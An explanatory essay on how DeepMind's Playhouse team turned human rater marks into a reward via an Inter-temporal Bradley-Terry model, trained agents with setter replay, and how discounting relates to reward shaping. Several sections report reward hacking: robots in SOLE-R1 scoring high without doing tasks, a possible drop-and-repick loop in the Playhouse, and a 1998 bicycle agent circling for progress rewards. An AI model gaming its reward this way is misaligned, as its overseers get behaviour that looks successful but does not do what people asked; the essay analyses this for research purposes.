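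The closest predecessor of the marks is *reward sketching*, used by Cabi and colleagues. An annotator goes through a video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show the robot's progress. Annotators can label hundreds of frames per minute this way, and any two moments can be compared. They largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but often disagreed about the scale. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained their reward model mainly on the order of moments within an episode, along with whether the robot had succeeded.

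If only the order is reliable, it makes sense to ask raters only for the direction of change, as the Playhouse team did. A curve would also be awkward to draw for a Playhouse episode, since each new instruction starts a new task. But unlike a curve, marks don't show whether the solver ended up better or worse off than at the start. For example, if a solver picks up the duck and then drops it in the wrong room, the rater places only a positive mark and a negative mark.

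Later research gives some support to the choice not to have people compare episodes. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments and found that other kinds matched or beat comparisons. However, a program generated all the feedback from the true reward, so the study didn't test whether people find two different episodes hard to compare, which was the Playhouse team's concern.

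*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It gives the example of a robot that drops a cup while moving it to a shelf. It is hard to say what fraction of the task is now complete, but the situation is clearly worse than a moment earlier. The researchers first trained a reward model on the time elapsed in successful runs, then added either comparisons between whole runs or judgments of better and worse moments within a run. The judgments within a run led to better policies on four simulated tasks. Every run was an attempt at a known task, so whole runs should be easier to compare there than in the Playhouse. The result therefore favours the Playhouse team's choice to collect judgments within a run.

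Nie and colleagues also defined a setback more strictly, counting a failed grasp only if the robot already had hold of the object. In Playhouse, people were instructed to give a negative mark for any clear mistake, so a solver that reached for the duck and missed could get one even though the duck hadn't moved.

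## Turning marks into a reward: the Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model

Reinforcement learning needs a number at every step, but the raters had made only about 14 marks per five-minute episode. The team therefore trained a network that outputs a utility $U(x_{\le t})$ at each step $t$, where $x_{\le t}$ is all the images and dialogue up to that step. Training pushes the utility up across a positive mark and down across a negative one. The team called this an *Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry* (IBT) model because it uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compare an earlier and a later moment of the same episode.

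### Sorting pairs of moments

The appendix to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the training procedure as a short algorithm. It takes a marked episode and goes through every pair of steps, an earlier $t_1$ and a later $t_2$. The penalty for a pair depends on the marks between the two steps. With $U(t)$ as shorthand for $U(x_{\le t})$, the rules are:

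| Marks between $t_1$ and $t_2$ | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\ln \sigma\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big)$ |
| Only negative | $-\ln \sigma\big(U(t_1) - U(t_2)\big)$ |
| None | $C \times \big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big)^2$ |
| Both kinds | No penalty, because the algorithm skips the pair |

If all the marks between two steps are positive, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty, with the later step as the rater's choice. If they are all negative, the earlier step is the choice. If there are no marks between the steps, the squared difference pulls their utilities together, with a strength set by the constant $C$. The algorithm skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them because the marks have no sizes, so the data can't be used to determine whether a pick-up outweighs a drop.

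Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the setter has asked the solver to put the duck on the shelf. The solver picks up the duck at step 3 (positive mark), drops it at step 6 (negative mark) and has it on the shelf at step 9 (positive mark). For simplicity, assume the rater did not mark the solver picking the duck up again. The algorithm doesn't specify how to treat a mark that falls exactly on one of the two steps being compared. Here, a mark at step 3 counts as lying between steps 2 and 3, but not between steps 3 and 4.

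Partway through training, the network might give these utilities:

| Steps | Marks between them | Utilities | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Positive | 1.0 and 2.5 | $-\ln \sigma(1.5) \approx 0.20$ |
| 4 and 7 | Negative | 2.5 and 3.0 | $-\ln \sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.97$ |
| 7 and 8 | None | 3.0 and 3.2 | $C \times 0.04$ |
| 1 and 10 | Positive, negative, positive | Any | None |

This network correctly assigns a higher utility to holding the duck than to not holding it, but its utilities don't reflect the drop. The penalty for steps 4 and 7 is therefore nearly five times the penalty for steps 2 and 4. Training changes the utilities in proportion to the slope of the penalty, which is 0.62 for the wrongly ordered pair and 0.18 for the other, so the wrongly ordered pair gets most of the correction. If training lowers $U(7)$ to 1.5, the penalty for steps 4 and 7 falls to 0.31.

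Ten steps make 45 pairs. Twelve pairs have only positive marks between their two steps, nine have only negative marks, and eight have none. The algorithm skips the other 16, which have both. The skipped pairs include steps 1 and 10, probably the pair a setter would care about most, because it would show whether the solver improved things overall.

A real episode has far more pairs. At MIA's rate of 3.75 images a second, five minutes contain 1,125 steps and about 632,000 pairs. If all 14 marks are positive, the algorithm uses every pair. If 14 evenly spaced marks alternate between positive and negative, it skips about four-fifths of the pairs, and the rest are fairly close together in time. The network therefore learns mostly about local changes from episodes with mixed marks. It also learns that the end is better than the beginning when the marks are all positive.

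The pairs are not independent pieces of evidence, of course. All 632,000 come from the same 14 clicks, usually by one person.

### What the unmarked pairs do

Without the squared penalty, the network could satisfy most of the comparisons by measuring time. Human solvers usually do well, so the recordings of two people contain long runs of positive marks. A utility that rose slightly at every step would order every pair in such a run correctly, but it would be useless as a reward because an agent could earn it by standing still.

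Later reward models for robots have this weakness. In a survey of 114 methods, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a common test checks only whether a model scores later frames of a successful video higher, so any score that rises with time will pass. They tested 27 reward models and found that the moment-by-moment scores followed the course of an attempt more closely than the state of the task. The IBT penalties discourage a score that simply rises with time, because it ranks every negative pair wrongly and incurs the squared penalty on every unmarked pair.

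The squared penalty also applies when one task ends and another begins. The setter's new instruction gets no mark because it is not something the solver did, so training pushes the utility to stay level across it. If the solver then makes progress on the new task, the utility should rise from there. The utility therefore works like a running score for the whole episode. A measure of how close the solver is to its current goal would instead have to drop back to the bottom with every new instruction.

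The algorithm treats the absence of a mark as a judgment that nothing changed, but sometimes the rater just didn't click. In Knox and Stone's TAMER, the program learned nothing when it received no feedback. In *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled stretches of robot recordings as progressing, regressing or stagnant, so a "stagnant" label meant a person had decided that nothing much was happening. The Playhouse raters had to mark everything the solver said, which makes a missing mark after a reply fairly informative. A missing mark after a movement is ambiguous, because raters could choose which movements to mark.

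A small calculation shows how this affects the utilities. Take two moments on either side of a pick-up, and suppose that raters mark such a pick-up as positive with probability $p$ and otherwise leave it unmarked. If $d$ is the rise in utility, the average penalty is

$$-p \ln \sigma(d) + (1-p)\, C d^2$$

The team did not publish the value of $C$. With $C = 1$, the best value of $d$ is about 1.1 if raters mark the pick-up nine times in ten, but only 0.22 if they mark it half the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real training involves many overlapping pairs and a network that generalises between them, but the size of a rise seems to depend heavily on how reliably raters mark that kind of event. Raters probably mark important events more reliably, but a dull and obvious event, such as walking into the right room, could also earn a large rise if raters always mark it.

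### A mismatch in the printed equation

The paper's main text also gives the loss as a single equation, which doesn't match the algorithm. The equation has no minus sign, it subtracts the preferred moment's utility from the other's, and it has no term for unmarked pairs. Minimising it as printed would still raise the preferred moment's utility, but it would push hardest on pairs the network already ranked correctly, and the loss could fall without limit. The algorithm uses the standard Bradley-Terry penalty, so the equation is most likely a misprint.

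### What the comparisons leave undetermined

As in any Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to every utility changes none of the penalties, so training cannot determine the overall level. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips from different runs, so a chain of comparisons could link clips across the data. IBT compares moments only within an episode, so each episode has its own free constant. A solver whose episode ends at a utility of 5 therefore did not necessarily do better than one whose episode ends at 3.

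Reward models for language models are in much the same position, since people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change the predicted choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of data in which people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, which doesn't show whether a given poem is better than a given program.

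This did little harm in the Playhouse work because the agent's reward is the change in utility from one step to the next, so any constant added to the utility cancels out. The constant would matter if someone used the raw utility to rank episodes or to decide whether a task was finished.

Cabi and colleagues did need to know whether a task was finished, so their loss set absolute reward levels as well as ranking moments within an episode. If an annotator's progress curve was more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the model had to score that frame at least 0.1 higher. A second condition, with ten times the weight, required scores of at least 0.9 for frames the annotator had drawn as successful and at most 0.7 for unsuccessful ones. These thresholds mean the same thing in every episode. The Playhouse marks could not have supplied them directly, because a positive mark can mean either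 that the solver finished an instruction or that it got a little closer.

The marks also only partly determine the order of moments within an episode. In the ten-step example, they put the held duck above the untouched duck, and both the held duck and the duck on the shelf above the dropped duck, but they don't determine whether the duck on the shelf ranks above the untouched duck. The network can still learn this from other episodes. If another solver carried a duck to a shelf without dropping it, that episode has only positive marks, so the network learns that its end is better than its start. To apply this to the ten-step example, the network has to recognise that both episodes end the same way. *ResponseRank* describes this kind of generalisation as one reason Bradley-Terry models learn sensible utilities, since a smooth network tends to give similar scores to similar items.

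Smoothness also helps keep the utilities finite. The penalty for a positive pair shrinks as the gap in utility grows but never reaches zero, so if raters always agreed, training could keep widening the gap forever. Cabi and colleagues' ranking penalty, by contrast, is zero once the gap reaches 0.1. In the Playhouse, the unmarked pairs probably limit the gap as well. Raters click a little early or late, so a sharp jump in utility will often fall just outside the marked interval, where it incurs the squared penalty.

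### A copy of the agent with one more output

A network that scores the duck episode has to recognise a duck, read the instruction and remember what has already happened. The agent could already do this to some extent, so the team built the reward model from the same parts and added a small network with a single output, the utility. By then the agent had 71 million parameters, and the transformer that combines images with text had eight layers, twice as many as in the original MIA.

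The memory is especially important for the utility, a running score that has to reflect tasks the solver finished minutes ago and objects no longer in view.

The team also started the reward model from the trained weights of the cloned agent. With only one mark per 80 steps on average, a network would have been slow to learn to recognize objects such as shelves from the marks alone. Cloning provides a target at every step, and the cloned agent had already learned to connect words with objects. The reward model only had to learn from the marks which changes people approved of.

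During training, the team added two more losses to the IBT loss and gave all three equal weight.

One was behavioural cloning itself. The reward model also had to predict what the human solver did next in recordings of two people, although these predictions are not used to compute the reward. The paper doesn't explain why this should help, but two reasons are plausible. To predict that a person holding a duck will turn towards the shelf, the network has to keep track of the duck and of what remains to be done, and it needs the same information to judge progress. Continued cloning should also stop the network from losing the abilities it started with while it learns from the much rarer marks.

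The other was the matching exercise from MIA's training, in which the network decides whether an image and an instruction come from the same episode. The team said this one was meant to improve generalisation. Like the agent, the reward model has to handle houses and situations missing from its training data. The problem is greater for the reward model, because reinforcement learning will change the behaviour it has to score.

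The team reported that both extra losses helped the reward model, but published no figures for a reward model trained without them. It had earlier shown that MIA did worse without the matching exercise. That gives the claim some support, but the result may not carry over to the reward model, because MIA chose actions rather than scoring them.

### Artificial failures

Most of what a solver does in the recordings relates to what the setter asked, which creates a shortcut for the reward model. If picking up an object usually earns a positive mark, the network can do fairly well by giving a high reward to every successful pick-up and ignoring the instruction.

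To discourage this, the team created an artificial failure from each episode with a probability of 0.33, to serve as a negative example. It did this in one of two ways. It could replace the setter's instruction with another from the same training batch, so that a solver who puts a duck on a shelf appears to be responding to a request to count the chairs. Or it could replace what the solver said with something a solver had said elsewhere, so that the answer to a question about a purple rocket might become "blue". One pass through the data would yield about 120,000 such examples without any extra work from raters.

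The paper does not specify which marks an altered episode receives. Presumably the marks that no longer fit become negative. If so, the network receives the same images twice, once with positive marks and once with negative ones, and can distinguish the two cases only by the text.

This resembles the matching exercise, which also pairs images with text from the wrong episode. But the artificial failures train the utility directly, while the matching exercise only trains a classifier attached to the network, in the hope that better internal representations will improve the utility.

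A randomly swapped instruction will occasionally fit what the solver did, though the team said this almost never happens. Swapped replies seem more of a problem. In the recordings used to train MIA, the average solver utterance was two words long, and at least a quarter were a single word. If many of these are "yes", "no" or a small number, a reply drawn at random will quite often be correct, and the network will learn from a wrong label. The team said only that the swaps led to more examples of incorrect dialogue.

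A random instruction is also usually wrong in an obvious way. For example, it may mention an object that isn't in the house. *RoboReward* (2026) uses a more careful version of the same idea for robots. A language model writes new instructions for a successful video, under which the same video would count as a partial success or a failure, and a second step checks them against the video. Even these instructions have gaps, according to Liang and colleagues. Changing the instruction teaches a model which task the robot should be doing, but it doesn't show the model a robot that attempts the right task and puts the object in the wrong place, because that requires a change in the scene.

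The Playhouse raters had also marked many real failures, so the artificial ones did not have to cover every kind of mistake. This gave the team an advantage over many later projects.

The team published no figures on how much the artificial failures helped either. The closest evidence comes from *ReWiND* (2025), which trains a reward model for robots mainly on successful demonstrations and creates failures by playing parts of the videos backwards. Without the reversed videos, the model was worse at ranking a robot's failed attempts. This supports the use of artificial failures in general, but they can help a model trained on almost no real failures more than one trained on millions of human marks.

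### Predicting the marks themselves

The team also trained a network to predict the marks directly instead of turning them into comparisons. The network was *autoregressive*, meaning it used the earlier entries in a sequence to predict the next. At each step, it gave the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark, and the penalty was $-\ln$ of the probability it had given to what the rater did. The starting weights, extra losses and artificial failures were the same as for IBT.

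To produce a reward, the model drew one of the three outcomes at random according to its probabilities. The agent received 1 for a positive mark, −1 for a negative mark and 0 for no mark.

Agents trained with this reward did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than agents trained with IBT, both on the scripted task of placing one object next to another and on the Standardised Test Suite. The team called these experiments preliminary and did not explain the gap. They may have put more work into tuning IBT, or the gap may come from differences between the two methods, which nobody has tested separately.

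The most likely cause is the timing of clicks. An autoregressive model has to predict the exact step at which a rater will click, which depends as much on how quickly the rater reacts as on what the solver does. In the ten-step example, suppose the rater clicks on the pick-up at step 4 instead of step 3. A model that confidently predicted a mark at step 3 is now wrong at both steps. IBT treats only seven of the 45 pairs differently because of the late click. The comparison of steps 2 and 5, for example, does not change.

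Marks are also rare. With 14 marks in 1,125 steps, a model that always predicts no mark is right almost 99% of the time, so much of the training signal comes from steps without a mark. IBT is balanced differently, because a single mark falls between the two steps of thousands of pairs.

The random draw adds noise to the reward. If the model gives a good pick-up a 60% chance of a positive mark, the agent receives 1 for it on some attempts and nothing on others. Reinforcement learning can average this out, but it needs more attempts to do so. In use, the model also received its own previous draw as input, whereas in training it had received the rater's actual previous mark, so one odd draw could disturb the ones that followed.

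A three-way prediction can work well under other conditions. Mao and colleagues trained a network to classify changes as progressing, regressing or stagnant, and added up the results to get a progress curve. A separate estimate of whether the task was complete fixed the level of the curve. They used the curve to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations during cloning, and their robot folded towels with a 99.4% success rate. Like the IBT comparisons, their labels describe the change between two moments, so the exact moment of a click doesn't matter. This fits the idea that timing was the problem in the Playhouse, although folding towels is a much narrower task.

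Another option is to show a network both items at once and have it pick the better one. A Bradley-Terry model scores each item separately, and only the penalty compares the two scores. *Robometer* (2026) compared the two approaches on robot videos. Letting the network attend to both videos together raised its agreement with the correct ranking from 0.325 to 0.655, where 1 is perfect. The Playhouse model would probably have gained less from such a change, because it has already processed the earlier of two moments when it scores the later one, and its memory can retain some of that information.

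## What the reward model learned and where it could mislead

The team checked the IBT model by running it on validation episodes held out of training and plotting the reward (the change in utility at each step) next to the raters' marks. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows two of these plots, one for a task and one for a question, and describes the match with human feedback as qualitative.

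### Yellow fruits and wrong answers

In the first plot, the setter asked an agent to make a row of yellow fruits. The reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and again when it put the fruit on the floor, and it fell when the agent grabbed a red one. Positive marks coincided with the rises, and a negative mark coincided with the fall.

A model that rewarded every pick-up would have given a positive reward for the red fruit too, so the network was not relying on that shortcut here. The plot is weaker evidence that the reward depended on the whole instruction. It doesn't test the word "row", for example, because the network rewarded putting the fruits on the floor and might have given just as much reward for yellow fruits scattered around the room. The team also didn't publish the scores for the same images with "yellow" changed to "red", although it had tested the 2020 discriminator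 by changing a colour word. Without those scores, it remains possible that the network learned only that switching to a different kind of object halfway through a task usually gets a negative mark.

For the question, the team replaced the agent's correct answers with wrong ones and ran the reward model again on the same episode. The model gave correct answers a positive reward and wrong answers a negative one, which was less negative for plausible answers than for incoherent ones. If a setter asks what colour a chair is, for instance, "blue" may be wrong but plausible, while "three beds" is incoherent.

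This is the better evidence of the two, because the images and the question stayed the same and only the answer could have changed the reward. But it covers only one question, and the model had trained on similar cases, since some of the artificial failures contained replies swapped in from other episodes.

It is tempting to read the difference between plausible and incoherent answers as a judgment of how bad each mistake is. The raters' marks had no sizes, though, so the difference must have come from somewhere else. A likely source is how often raters had approved of similar replies. Suppose that, among replies the network can't tell apart, a fraction $q$ got positive marks and the rest got negative ones. If $d$ is the change in utility across the reply, the average Bradley-Terry penalty is

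$$-q \ln \sigma(d) - (1-q) \ln \sigma(-d)$$

and it is lowest at $d = \ln \frac{q}{1-q}$. If "blue" turns out to be right in 20% of such cases, the best value of $d$ is −1.39. If an incoherent reply gets a positive mark 2% of the time, because a rater slipped, the best value is −3.89. Real training is messier than this, but it suggests that the size of a negative reward mostly measures how confident the network is that a rater would object. A harmless slip that raters always mark could then cost the agent more than a serious mistake that they sometimes miss.

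The reward model may also make the same mistakes as the agent, because both started from the weights of a cloned agent. If the agent mistakes a cyan chair for a blue one, the reward model may do the same and reward the wrong answer. One successful example isn't enough to show how often this happens.

### What the team did not measure

The obvious way to test a model trained on comparisons is to count how often it orders two moments the way the rater did, using marked episodes it hasn't seen. The team had suitable episodes but didn't publish this percentage. Readers would also need to know how often raters agree with each other to interpret it. The paper shows one episode that six people marked, but gives no overall rate of agreement.

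The paper doesn't report *calibration* either, which is how well a model's probabilities match what actually happens. If the utility rises by 2 between two moments, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a rater prefers the later one. If the model is calibrated, raters will prefer the later one in about 88% of such cases. Calibration matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of each change as well as its direction. A model could order every pair correctly and still reward the agent more for entering the right room than for finishing the task, for example if the utility rose by 2 when the agent entered the room and by only 0.5 when it put the duck on the shelf.

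The team also did not systematically test the reward model on unusual instructions, although its data included plenty of them. The paper lists the 162 setter instructions used to test the agents. In several, the setter asks the solver to put things into a bin, but one reads "Remove all objects from the bin in play room", so putting an object in the bin can be progress under one instruction and a mistake under another. Other setters asked the solver to break a plate or eat two fruits. People judged the agents' attempts at these instructions, but the team published no comparison of those judgments with the reward model's scores for the same attempts.

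Finally, it is unclear whether people would keep rating an agent more highly as it trained for longer against the reward model. The average modelled reward rose throughout training and was similar on practice and held-out episodes, so the agent had not just memorised the episodes it practised on. But the same reward model scored both sets, so an agent that exploited a flaw in the model could have raised both averages. The agent also improved on a scripted test of putting one object next to another, which is independent evidence, but only for one narrow skill. The team did not have people score agents from successive stages of training, which would have shown whether human approval levels off or falls while the modelled reward keeps rising.

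People preferred the finished agent to the cloned one, so any flaws in the reward model did not cancel out its benefits. The team cared most about this result, but it is only indirect evidence about the reward model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a better policy doesn't by itself show that the reward tracks progress faithfully, because the outcome also depends on factors such as exploration and policy design.

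### Behaviour that nobody has marked

The team warned that its reward model was local: its scores are useful only for behaviour close to that in the recordings, because raters can mark only the behaviour they see. As reinforcement learning changes the agent, people have to provide more marks.

Suppose the agent discovers that it can gather the yellow fruits faster by pushing them along with a chair. If no rater has marked anything similar, the reward model still outputs a utility, but that number may have little to do with what a rater would think. These errors don't average out during training, because the agent learns to do more of whatever the model overrates.

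*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how serious this problem can get. The researchers trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, using only a learned progress score as the reward, and compared predicted progress with real success. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 supplied the score, the robots failed mostly through *reward hacking*, reaching a high score without doing the task. This happened less often with the researchers' own reward model. But when they trained a version of it only on expert runs and reversed copies of them, without realistic clumsy attempts, reward hacking increased substantially.

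Nie and colleagues found a similar weakness without training a policy. They took 46 held-out runs in which a robot lost ground and never recovered, and checked whether reward models scored the setbacks lower than the moments before them. A model trained only on elapsed time in successful runs did so in 42% of comparisons. Adding training on judgments of real setbacks raised this to only 54%.

The Playhouse team faced less risk than these two experiments might suggest. Its agent was already fairly competent when reinforcement learning began, its raters had marked millions of moments, including many real mistakes, and continued cloning pushed the agent towards human behaviour. But the marks used to train the general-purpose agent's reward model came from recordings of people and imitation-trained agents, so they did not cover the new behaviour that the agent learned from the reward.

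The natural remedy is to collect new marks from raters. DeepMind described a cycle in which people give instructions to the improved agent, raters mark the recordings, and the team updates the reward model and trains the agent again. The team ran two rounds of this cycle, but only for building towers. Covering everything people might ask the agent to do would take far more work, and each round of training would change the agent's behaviour again.

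### When the solver has to take a step back

The paper's other main warning is that the marks may make agents short-sighted. Raters may concentrate on events that are easy to judge on the spot, and the method treats every mark as equally important. An agent might then avoid an action that raters have often marked as a mistake, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal.

Suppose a blue book is stacked on a red one, and the setter asks for a tower with the blue book at the bottom. The solver has to move the blue book to the floor and place the red book on top of it. In most other episodes, taking a book off a tower undoes the solver's work, so the model may have learned to give −1 for it. If placing the red book then earns +1, the total is zero, the same as for standing still, even though the setter now has the right tower. With discounting, the solver does worse than if it had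 stood still, because the −1 comes before the +1.

The IBT algorithm can't correct this directly. Marks of both kinds fall between the old tower and the new one, so the algorithm skips that comparison.

Raters could prevent the problem by giving the unstacking a positive mark. Their instructions allowed this, since the step brings the solver closer to what the setter asked for, and they could move forward in the recording to see what happened next. But the reward model has to score the unstacking before it has seen the rebuilding. If the cloned agent usually left its towers in pieces, a negative score is a reasonable prediction for that agent, but it becomes wrong as the agent gets better at rebuilding. New marks would help here too, but only if the agent rebuilds often enough for raters to see it, and the negative reward discourages it from unstacking in the first place.

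Later reward models have failed on tasks like this. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on robot tasks where the current image doesn't reveal how far the robot has got. In one task, the robot has to move each red block onto a green mat and then back to its original place. The progress score dropped each time the robot returned a block, although returning it was part of the task. Across all the tasks, the models' average errors ranged from 16 to 31 points on a 100-point scale, and even models with access to the whole history made large errors.

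The researchers then replaced the overall instruction with a handwritten one for the current step and gave each model the true level of progress at the start of that step. This reduced the errors by 77% to 82%. When each model started from its own previous estimate instead, the errors fell by 7% to 70%. This suggests that the Playhouse model was less prone to these errors on short requests, because a setter who gives one instruction at a time already identifies the solver's current step. Towers and rows are harder because a single instruction covers many steps.

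The Playhouse paper suggests having people judge longer stretches of an interaction, which would make feedback scarcer. An episode has about four instructions, so one judgment per instruction would replace its 14 marks with about four judgments, each covering about 280 steps. A rater would presumably approve of a rebuilt tower, but that judgment wouldn't show which steps had helped.

Raters could also do both. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark stretches where a robot performed poorly or lost ground, as well as the points where it completed each part of the task. In their example, a robot assembling a model aeroplane drops a screw after finishing six of nine parts. If one only adds up local gains and losses, as Mao and colleagues did, the progress curve falls only slightly after the drop, and a long run of losses could reduce the credit for the six finished parts.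 With the completion points, the curve falls straight to six ninths and stays there until the robot recovers. This comparison is an illustration on one recording. The researchers also measured annotation time, which was 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 1.4 when annotators marked only the bad stretches.

This method still gives every part of a task equal credit, but one of those parts can be a necessary step back. If the list for the two books includes "take the blue book off", the solver earns credit for doing it. But someone has to write that list, and Playhouse setters improvised their tasks. It would have been simpler to also ask raters, at the end of each instruction, whether things were better than when the solver started. For the two books, that would provide the comparison that the IBT algorithm skips.

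## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and every attempt in the Playhouse needs a setter. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that training during live play with people is difficult because most existing algorithms are too unstable and need too much data. The team mostly used recordings of human setters instead, a method it called setter replay. It could also have collected a vast number of human-agent episodes and learned only from those, or trained a second network to play the setter.

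### Practising with a recorded setter

The program picks a recorded episode and rebuilds its house, with the rooms, furniture and toys as they were at the start. It then replays the human setter's movements and typed chat instructions step by step, with the same timing as in the recording. The agent controls the solver's robot and acts freely. At every step, the reward model receives the agent's view and the conversation and outputs a utility, which the program turns into a reward.

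Suppose a setter typed "put the yellow duck on the shelf" 20 seconds into an episode. The agent gets the same request in the same house at the same point. It may do what the recorded solver did, find a shorter route, or pick up the wrong duck. Nobody has to be present, and the program can rerun the episode as often as training requires.

The team introduced setter replay in 2020 because the Playroom agent, acting as setter early in training, gave instructions that no solver could have carried out. The recordings supplied sensible instructions from the start.

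The main drawback is that a replayed setter can't react. If the agent asks "The white or the red one?", it gets no answer unless the recorded solver happened to ask something similar at about the same time. Raters had given relevant questions positive marks, so the reward model may still reward the agent for asking. The agent would then practise asking questions but get little practice at using the answers.

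Replayed instructions can also come at the wrong time. Human setters watched the solver to decide when to give the next instruction, but a replay gives it on the recorded schedule, even if the agent is still busy with the last one. For one of the prompts, setters had to ask for an object and then hold it. A replayed setter will reach for that object at the recorded moment, whether or not the agent has brought it. A follow-up such as "now put it back" makes no sense if the agent never picked anything up.

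The agent can also practise only tasks that people have recorded. This seems a smaller drawback, since setters improvised hundreds of thousands of different instructions. Finally, the method needs a simulator that can restore a room exactly. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* acknowledged that depending on setter replay would be impractical with a real robot.

### From utilities to rewards

The reward at each step is the change in utility. With $U(t)$ again short for $U(x_{\le t})$,

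$$r_t = U(t+1) - U(t)$$

If the utility rises from 1.0 to 2.5 when the agent picks up the duck, the agent receives 1.5. If it then drops the duck and the utility falls to 1.5, the agent receives −1. Without discounting, all the intermediate utilities cancel when one adds up the rewards of an episode with $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = U(T) - U(0)$$

According to the paper, reinforcement learning optimises this total. The total doesn't depend on how the agent completes the task, so an agent that puts the duck on the shelf immediately scores no higher than one that wastes four minutes first.

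However, the team trained with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.96$, and then the utilities no longer cancel completely. In an episode of three steps, the discounted sum is

$$\big(U(1)-U(0)\big) + \gamma\big(U(2)-U(1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(U(3)-U(2)\big)$$

$U(1)$ appears twice, once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of $-\gamma$, so $(1-\gamma)\,U(1)$ is left over. In the same way, $\gamma(1-\gamma)\,U(2)$ is left over from the two appearances of $U(2)$. For an episode of any length, this gives

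$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t = -U(0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}U(t) + \gamma^{T-1}U(T)$$

The weights on $U(1)$ to $U(T)$ add up to 1, so the discounted sum is a weighted average of the utilities after the start, minus the utility at the start. $U(1)$ has a weight of 4%, $U(2)$ has 3.84%, and each later step has 4% less weight than the one before. The undiscounted sum depends only on the final utility and the utility at the start, but discounting from the start of a five-minute episode with 1,125 steps reduces the final utility's weight to about $10^{-20}$.

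The same formula applies from any later step, with that step as the new start. At every step, the best policy is to raise the utility soon and then keep it high. Suppose that putting the duck on the shelf raises the utility by 2. The rise is worth $2 \times 0.96^{20} \approx 0.88$ if it comes 20 decisions from now, but only 0.39 if it comes after 40. Discounting rewards the agent for acting quickly, although the raters' marks recorded only what the solver did, not how fast.

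### Dropping the duck to pick it up again

Rewarding an agent for progress can lead it to go round in circles. In a well-known case from 1998, researchers training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle rewarded it each time it moved towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent kept circling near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) uses this case as a warning in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

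In the Playhouse, the agent's reward includes losses as well as gains. Suppose an agent gains 1 for picking up a duck and loses 1 for dropping it. If it picks up the duck now and keeps it, its discounted total is 1. If it repeatedly drops the duck and picks it up again, with ten decisions between one event and the next, its total is about 0.60. If the team had rewarded only gains, this repetition would have earned 1.79, more than keeping the duck.

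In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tried such a rises-only bonus in small grid worlds where an agent must reach a goal. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs.

But the Playhouse reward has weaker protection against loops than this arithmetic suggests. In a grid world, the distance to the goal is the same every time the agent stands on the same square. The Playhouse utility depends on everything that has happened in the episode, so it may not return to its old level after the agent picks up an object and drops it. If it rises by 1.5 and falls by 1, the agent gains 0.5 from each loop. IBT training doesn't directly prevent this, because it doesn't compare the moment before the pick-up with the moment after the drop. The network would have to learn from other episodes that an untouched duck and a dropped duck are about equally good. The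 team did not report any such loops.

### Reward shaping with nothing underneath

Differences of this kind have a long history as an aid to reinforcement learning. In *reward shaping*, a researcher adds extra rewards to the true reward of a task to help an agent that would otherwise rarely receive any. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they have the form

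$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where the *potential* $\Phi(s)$ is any function of the situation $s$, such as a rough estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. They also proved that no other form offers this guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

The reason is again that terms cancel, so the discounted sum of the extra rewards is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change where it started, so the second term doesn't affect which behavior is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes the first term. Otherwise the shaping can change which outcome is best. In Grześ's example, an agent can end up in a state with a reward of 100 or in one with a reward of 0. If the first has a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1,000, the agent will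 prefer the second for any discount factor above about 0.1.

Because of this guarantee, a bad potential can waste a lot of the agent's time but can't change which behavior is optimal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar placed a goal on the far side of a line of lava with a single gap. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, didn't speed up learning and more than doubled the number of deaths early in training. A potential based on the shortest walkable route did speed up learning.

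The Playhouse reward is similar to shaping. The main difference is that a shaping reward is added to a true reward, whereas the changes in utility are the only reward used in the reinforcement learning. If the reward model is wrong about what people want, the policy that maximizes this reward is wrong too.

The other difference is the missing $\gamma$ in front of $U(t+1)$, and here the team could not have used the textbook form. If $\gamma U(t+1) - U(t)$ had been the only reward, its discounted sum would have been $\gamma^T U(T) - U(0)$. With 1,125 steps, the first term all but vanishes, and the agent could have done almost nothing at the start of an episode to change its total. One can rewrite the reward that the team did use as

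$$U(t+1) - U(t) = \big[\gamma U(t+1) - U(t)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,U(t+1)$$

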